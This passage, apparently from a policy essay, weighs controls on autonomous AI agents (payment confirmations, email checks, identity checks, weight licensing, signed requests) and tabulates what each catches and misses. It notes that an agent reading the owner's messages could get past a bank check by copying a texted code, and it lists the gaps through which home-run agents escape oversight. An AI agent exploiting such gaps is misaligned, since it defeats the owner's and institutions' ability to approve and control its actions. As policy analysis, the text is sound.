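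An agent could still choose a train ticket and fill in the payment form, but the owner would have to touch the phone before any money moved. This is close to what an autonomy ban would require, and the bank would not need access to the owner's computer. An agent that can read the owner's messages could get around the check by copying a code sent by text, though it could not supply a fingerprint. The owner might also approve requests without reading them, as Claude Code's users often seem to do.

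Such confirmations are less promising for email. The provider can't tell whether a person or an agent wrote a reply, so it would have to ask everyone to confirm every message. If each confirmation took ten seconds, someone who sends 20 emails a day would spend about 20 hours a year on them. A provider could ask only when an account suddenly sent hundreds of messages, but that would catch spammers and miss the inbox agent. People who run their own mail servers would avoid the checks.

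Banks and shops could therefore control the actions that do the most direct damage, and they would learn little new in doing so. They would have no control over an agent that sorts files, analyses documents or writes software on its owner's machine, because that work doesn't involve them. Identity checks by cloud providers would cover agents on rented machines, and liability for harm would deter owners whom a victim could trace. Neither measure would stop an agent from running at home.

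| Control | What it would catch | What it would miss | Who would be monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to publish weights | New models from developers within the law's reach | Existing copies and foreign releases | Developers |
| Duties on hosting sites | Easy downloads of listed models | Torrents, foreign sites and altered copies | People who download, if sites check identities |
| Export controls | Foreign access to closed models and advanced chips | Published weights and domestic use | Customers of AI, chip and cloud companies |
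| Filtering the training data | Specific dangerous knowledge | The general ability to act as an agent | Nobody |
| Safe harbours | Developers and users who want legal protection | People who don't care about it | Only those who claim protection |
| Signed requests | Agents whose operators cooperate | Home-made agents that leave the signature out | Agent operators |
| Recognition by websites | Some agents that behave unlike people | Agents that imitate people or use ordinary mail connections | Every visitor |
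| Personhood credentials | Large numbers of accounts run by one person | An agent using its owner's credential | Everyone who needs an account |
| Confirmation of payments | Payments that nobody approved | Careless approvals, exempt payments and work on the device | Customers, by a bank that already sees the payment |
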